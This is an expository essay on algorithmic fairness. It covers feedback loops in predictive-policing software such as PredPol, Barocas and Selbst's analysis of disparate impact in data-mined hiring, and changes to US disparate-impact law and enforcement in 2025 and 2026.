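A feedback loop can therefore preserve a disparity, amplify it or, under a cautious rule, shrink it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) claims that the policing software PredPol "not only calcifies such bias, but also enhances it". In this example, the proportional rule preserves the bias, and only the rules that concentrate patrols increase it.

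PredPol seems closer to the concentrating kind. The software borrows its method from the study of earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. It estimates the crime rate in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over past incidents, each at a time tᵢ. Every recorded incident raises the forecast by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ sets the size of the boost. Each day the police go to the areas with the highest forecasts. The primer quotes an explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better than crime: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers are not everywhere, so the police miss some of the crimes in the places they don't visit.

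The result also changes if the districts have different amounts of crime. If District A has 10% more crime than District B, A's records grow both because it has more patrols and because each patrol finds more crime. Under the proportional rule, the ratio of A's patrols to B's rises by 10% every round. Starting from an equal split, A has 72% of the patrols after ten rounds and 92% after 25.

### The urn model

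Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for police who use all their past records. They modelled the records as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in District A and a black ball for each one in District B. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

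When crime is equal, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting records and chance, not on the true crime rates. With six red balls and four black ones at the start, A's final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across runs. When an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second, although it has only about 52% of the crime. This happens even if the early records favoured the first district, so a runaway loop can start without biased records.

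Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. Using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, Ensign and colleagues calculated that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the records included only crimes that police discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives it about 60%. But this assumes that residents of both areas report the same proportion of crimes. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reporting varies with trust in the police, so a major source of bias may be the community rather than the police.

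In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, PredPol did worse than the urn. Its predictions varied widely between runs, and it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents. They proposed discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this correction, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the right share.

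### Baltimore and the evidence from real policing

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and two versions of hot spot policing. Hot spot policing is an older approach that sends officers to places with a high density of past crime. One version used the past month's records and the other used at least a year's. The comparison matters because three-quarters of US police agencies have formally adopted hot spot policing, according to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025).

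Semsar and colleagues ran each method in eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and two had a 75% chance. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, in six under the one-month version of hot spot policing and in three under the longer version. Yet PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven scenarios and the most equal across neighbourhoods in six. It started from a better position but got worse faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking.

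The racial results were less predictable. When PredPol used records of aggravated assault, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. The bias also subsided at times, as newly reported crimes drew officers elsewhere. These results support Schultz's general worry about feedback, but not the assumption that the loop always works against the same group or that data mining is worse than the method it replaces.

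The simulation treats the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so it can't show how biased those records were to begin with. Schultz later took up this problem in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford 2019), which argued that many police departments had built predictive systems on data from periods of racially biased and sometimes unlawful policing. A feedback loop would still do harm if it preserved the pattern in such records without amplifying it.

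Both Ensign's model and the Baltimore simulation also leave out deterrence. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that violent crime fell by an average of 11% in the hot spots that Dallas police targeted during the first year of a new strategy, with no sign that it had moved elsewhere. If patrols had the same effect in District A of the earlier example, A would account for 57% of recorded crimes instead of 60%, and patrols would start to even out under the proportional rule. Under the squared rule, A's share of patrols would still rise, to 64%. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) models police who react to slightly outdated data. They suppress one hot spot while another emerges elsewhere, so crime oscillates and patrols do not stay concentrated in one place permanently.

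Direct evidence from real deployments is limited. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the Los Angeles neighbourhoods where PredPol recommended the most police time were disproportionately poor and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole. This matches the concern about protected classes, but the recommendations alone don't show whether officers followed them or whether a feedback loop produced the pattern. Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2018 randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine how patrols became concentrated over time, and the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records.

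### An awkward fit

Schultz's charge does not fit neatly into Barocas's final grouping of intent, avoidable error and greater discernment. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction, which suggests that the error in the records is avoidable. But in the example, the police's own reasonable decision skewed their next one, without the faulty initial sample that a city relying on Street Bump might have. This is why Barocas writes that relying on data mining "introduces the bias".

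Part of the charge would also hold if the data were perfect. Suppose District A has 60% of the crime and the police, knowing this, send it 60% of the patrols. If the chance of catching an offender is proportional to patrols, someone who commits a crime in A is one and a half times as likely to be caught as someone who commits the same crime in B. Ensign and colleagues would count this allocation as a success, because their stated goal is for each area's share of police to match its share of crime. Anyone who objects to the disproportion itself, as in the view for which Barocas cites Harcourt, would still have a complaint. It would be closer to Brill's and Croll's complaints about accurate predictions than to a complaint about error.

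## Whether fair procedures are enough

Barocas's closing argument involves two principles, procedural fairness and distributive justice, which call for different remedies. He calls procedural fairness the dominant idea of justice in anti-discrimination law. To meet the concerns of critics who want it, regulators can enforce the existing ban on prejudice, and data miners can correct their samples and test their models. These remedies do not help critics who object, on grounds of distributive justice, to what firms do with accurate predictions.

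According to Barocas, most commentators had so far stressed procedure, but a growing number thought that even the strictest procedural remedies were not enough where inequality persisted.

Barocas expects critics to struggle to keep switching between the principles. He is right about cases where accuracy and equality conflict, the only ones in which critics have to choose a principle. If a bank's model underrates women because their records are incomplete, the bank can complete the records, which may satisfy both kinds of critic. If an accurate model refuses most applicants from a poor district, there is no mistake to correct. The bank could ignore some of what it knows, or the government could subsidize the loans, but a critic who cared only about procedure would have no reason to ask for either.

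Barocas's categories are also less distinct than they look, because he includes concern about how errors are distributed across social groups under procedural fairness. Suppose one model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women, while another wrongly rejects 10% of each. If there are equal numbers of qualified men and women, both models wrongly reject the same number of people, so someone who prefers the second model is already making a judgment about distribution.

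### An old dispute in the law

Barocas calls disparate impact the legal counterpart of distributive justice, and adds that many people dispute its use for redistribution. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memorandum by Justice Department lawyers hostile to the doctrine, recounts much of the long legal argument he cites to defend data mining's critics.

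Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, forbids discrimination "because of" a protected trait. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even without discriminatory intent, because Congress had aimed the law at consequences as well as motives. Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court held that, under the Constitution, a neutral law is not invalid simply because it affects more people of one race. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact, the theory of discrimination applied in *Griggs*, into Title VII.

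Even *Griggs* can support more than one theory. The Court spoke of removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A defender of procedural fairness could accept that goal, since a useless test is a bad procedure. Disparate impact doctrine becomes redistributive only if it also applies to tests that predict job performance. Justice Scalia thought the doctrine distorted procedure either way. In a 2009 case about a promotion exam for firefighters, he wrote that it places "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers monitor the racial results of their policies.

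### *Big Data's Disparate Impact*

Barocas and Selbst apply this dispute to hiring by data mining in a law article they posted on 11 August 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), they summarised the argument for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and traced unintended discrimination to four points in the process.

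| Stage | What can go wrong | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | The chosen measure of a "good" employee disadvantages a protected class | Another measure, though reasonable people may disagree about which |
| Learning by example | Past ratings reflect prejudice, or the records include too few members of a group | Fairer or fuller records, if any exist |
| Choosing the level of detail | A crude fact, such as a college's reputation, hides capable people | More detailed information, at a cost |
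| Using proxies | An accurate predictor is closely correlated with a protected trait | Giving up the predictor and some accuracy |

Prejudice in records is especially hard to detect. Suppose a company has 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each do the job well. Supervisors rate all 50 of those men as good but only 30 of those women. A model that reproduces the ratings exactly will seem 100% accurate when the company checks it against its own files, although it misjudges 40% of the women who do the job well. Barocas and Selbst make the general point that an employer with biased data has no unbiased data for comparison, so the model will pass standard tests.

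James Grimmelmann, a law professor, reviewed the draft for the online journal Jotwell in November 2014 and used St George's Hospital as an example of the problem. The hospital trained a program to reproduce its staff's assessments of medical school applicants, and the program matched them with 90% to 95% fidelity. The staff's earlier decisions had been racist and sexist, so the program's were too.

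Barocas and Selbst use commuting distance as an example of a proxy. Evolv, which predicted staff turnover for employers, found that this distance was one of the best predictors of whether someone would leave. It dropped the measure because housing segregation could make distance a proxy for race, but other companies kept using it. Suppose 40% of black applicants and 70% of white applicants live near a workplace. An employer that considers only nearby applicants will consider black applicants at 57% of the white rate (40 ÷ 70), even if it never learns anyone's race and correctly predicts who will stay.

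A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice falls disproportionately on a protected class.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Barocas and Selbst concluded that the test deals poorly with models that are "too good". If leaving early matters to the job and distance predicts it, the employer has a strong defence at the second step. Models that are "not good enough" should be easier to challenge, because the employer could repair them. But a worker may be unable to find the fault, and an employer that bought the software may be unable to repair it. Barocas and Selbst thought a stricter reading of "necessity" would exclude faulty models but would also nearly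 end data mining in employment, which they didn't want.

The workshop paper lacks much of this. Its section on statistical bias covers people missing from the data, but not prejudiced ratings of people in it, and it mentions disparate impact in a single sentence. The article also describes a tension between anticlassification, the theory that law should stop people from being treated differently because of their group, and antisubordination, the theory that law should undo the lower standing of disadvantaged groups. Raising the underrated women's scores to offset the supervisors' prejudice would serve antisubordination, but the employer would have to classify applicants by sex to do it.

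These theories only partly overlap with procedural fairness and distributive justice. A wrong guess about someone who searched for a deep fat fryer is a procedural failure that involves no protected group. Accurate insurance prices can burden sick people who have no protected trait in common. Title VII covers neither case, so the article is more precise partly because it leaves out some of the workshop paper's complaints.

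The authors' emphasis also changed. In the testimony, they described deliberate masking, the danger in Croll's story about music and loans, as the main concern of people worried about big data. They considered it less pressing than unintended harm, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from going to the trouble of disguising it. They cited Croll for this but not the workshop paper, which had examined his post in detail.

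Barocas and Selbst also proposed that employers change the working conditions that data mining takes as given, which would partly avoid the choice between principles. More training or a workplace better suited to parents could improve the results of employees who a model predicts will fail, without changing anyone's score because of their group.

### Easier proof and a broader complaint

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, are more hopeful about proving discrimination. They argue that human decisions are often so ambiguous that a court can't tell whether anyone discriminated, and that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove if the law sets suitable requirements. An investigator can change the entry for an applicant's sex and run a program again, but can't rerun a manager's decision in the same way.

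This is a strong answer to worries about hidden prejudice if the employer keeps the model and its data and the investigator can get them. It helps less with the underrated women, because the files would show that the model had learned from supervisors' ratings, but someone would still have to show that the ratings were unfair. Better evidence also can't settle whether the commuting rule is wrong. An employer can use it to estimate how much turnover would rise without the rule, but the employer or a court must then decide whether that increase is worth accepting.

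The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann thinks the argument begins too narrowly. In *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), she argues that work on algorithmic fairness has inherited three limits of anti-discrimination thinking: a focus on individual wrongdoers, on one kind of disadvantage at a time, and on a limited set of goods. Checking a hiring model by race and then by sex, for example, could miss a problem that affects only black women. Her deeper objection is that such checks leave in place the social hierarchy that gave some groups their advantage.

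Her criticism also applies to distributive justice, if that means only a fairer division of jobs and loans. It explains why correcting a model may do little to change the lives of the people it used to reject. But a court needs a defendant and a remedy, and identifying a hierarchy provides neither, so her argument is more useful for deciding what society should change than for deciding a lawsuit.

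### Disparate impact law in 2025 and 2026

The US government has since sided with procedural fairness in the dispute Barocas described, though only in the limited sense of banning intentional discrimination. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025, directed federal agencies away from disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The department took no public comment, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental and energy law programme. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists similar final rules from the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments between May and July 2026. Private plaintiffs already could not bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) points out, so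 ending federal investigations removed the main remaining route.

In a memorandum of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel extended the campaign to employment. It concluded that disparate impact may serve only to detect likely intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the law presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Workers must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

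Under the memorandum, almost any data mining model with some plausible connection to the job would pass. That protects accurate proxies such as commuting distance, but also many careless models, because the memorandum rejects the EEOC's existing rules on validation studies, which employers use to show that a selection method works. Barocas's idea of procedural fairness includes freedom from avoidable error, so the memorandum abandons much of what he meant by a fair procedure as well as opposing distributive justice.

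It could even discourage the correction that Evolv made. According to the memorandum, a neutral action taken to alter racial balance is itself intentional discrimination. An employer that stopped considering commuting distance because it excluded too many black applicants might have to defend that decision. Barocas and Selbst had warned that altering a model's results would be legally contentious, but they also urged designers to consider disparate impact from the start.

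The EEOC has moved in the same direction:

- On 30 June 2026 it voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, defended the decision as equal treatment for every individual, in a statement quoted by HR Dive (2026). This favours anticlassification and procedural fairness.
- In July EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers and other organisations give the makeup of their workforces. Without those figures, regulators would find unequal results harder to see, which weakens distributive claims.
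- In October it withdrew its 2012 guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported. Employers thereby lost federal advice on a neutral criterion that can have unequal effects.
- It also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Barocas and Selbst had relied on those guidelines for their analysis of validation, so their removal would weaken protection against error as well as unequal results.

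The FTC has also given up disparate impact cases. It reasoned that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In 2013, Ramirez, then the FTC's chair, had asked companies to prevent even accidental classification by race.

Title VII's disparate impact provisions remain in force, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce them, according to the National Law Review. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) adds that liability under state and local laws survives. In *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, the law firm Hinckley Allen describes the Justice Department's memorandum and the EEOC's June vote as not binding. An employer that stopped checking its hiring model because of the memorandum could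 therefore still lose in court. These laws still allow distributive claims, though the business necessity defence limits them, as it did in 2014.

The Supreme Court may change the legal position again. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Pupils enter a lottery if they score well enough on a standardized test, and those from richer schools need higher scores. A group of parents says the district designed this neutral-looking policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans.

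Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils' share of places was no lower than their share of applicants. Comparing their share of places before and after the policy changed could give a different result. If they made up 30% of applicants and their share of places fell from 50% to 35%, they would still be over-represented, but they would have lost almost a third of their places, assuming the total stayed the same. The Court will decide whether people who allege intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm at all. A ruling for the parents would favour procedural fairness and make policies with distributive aims easier to challenge. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could also affect disparate impact in employment.

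### Barocas's later work

Barocas continued to examine what people mean by fairness and bias, now in technical research. In 2021 he, Shira Mitchell and three others published *Algorithmic Fairness*, which catalogues mathematical definitions of fairness and the choices and assumptions behind them.

The choice between definitions of fairness can change who gets a loan. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 70 people, so it makes no errors in either group, but its approval rates are 50% and 20%. If the lender must approve 35 people from each group, it has to refuse 15 in A who would repay and approve 15 in B who would default. Equal error rates and equal approval rates are both reasonable definitions of fairness, but the lender can satisfy both here only by deliberately making mistakes, for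 instance by drawing lots. The arithmetic shows what a lender gives up under each definition, but it can't determine which one the lender should adopt.

In 2020 Barocas, Su Lin Blodgett and two colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology, software that processes or produces human language. *Language (Technology) is Power* found that the papers' reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent, and that their measurements often did not match those reasons. Blodgett and her co-authors asked researchers to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, to whom, in what way and why. Barocas had put similar questions to the commentators in 2014, when he was examining a handful of quotations rather than a body of research. The 2020 paper also counted harms that do not deny anyone a loan or a job, such as software repeating demeaning stereotypes.
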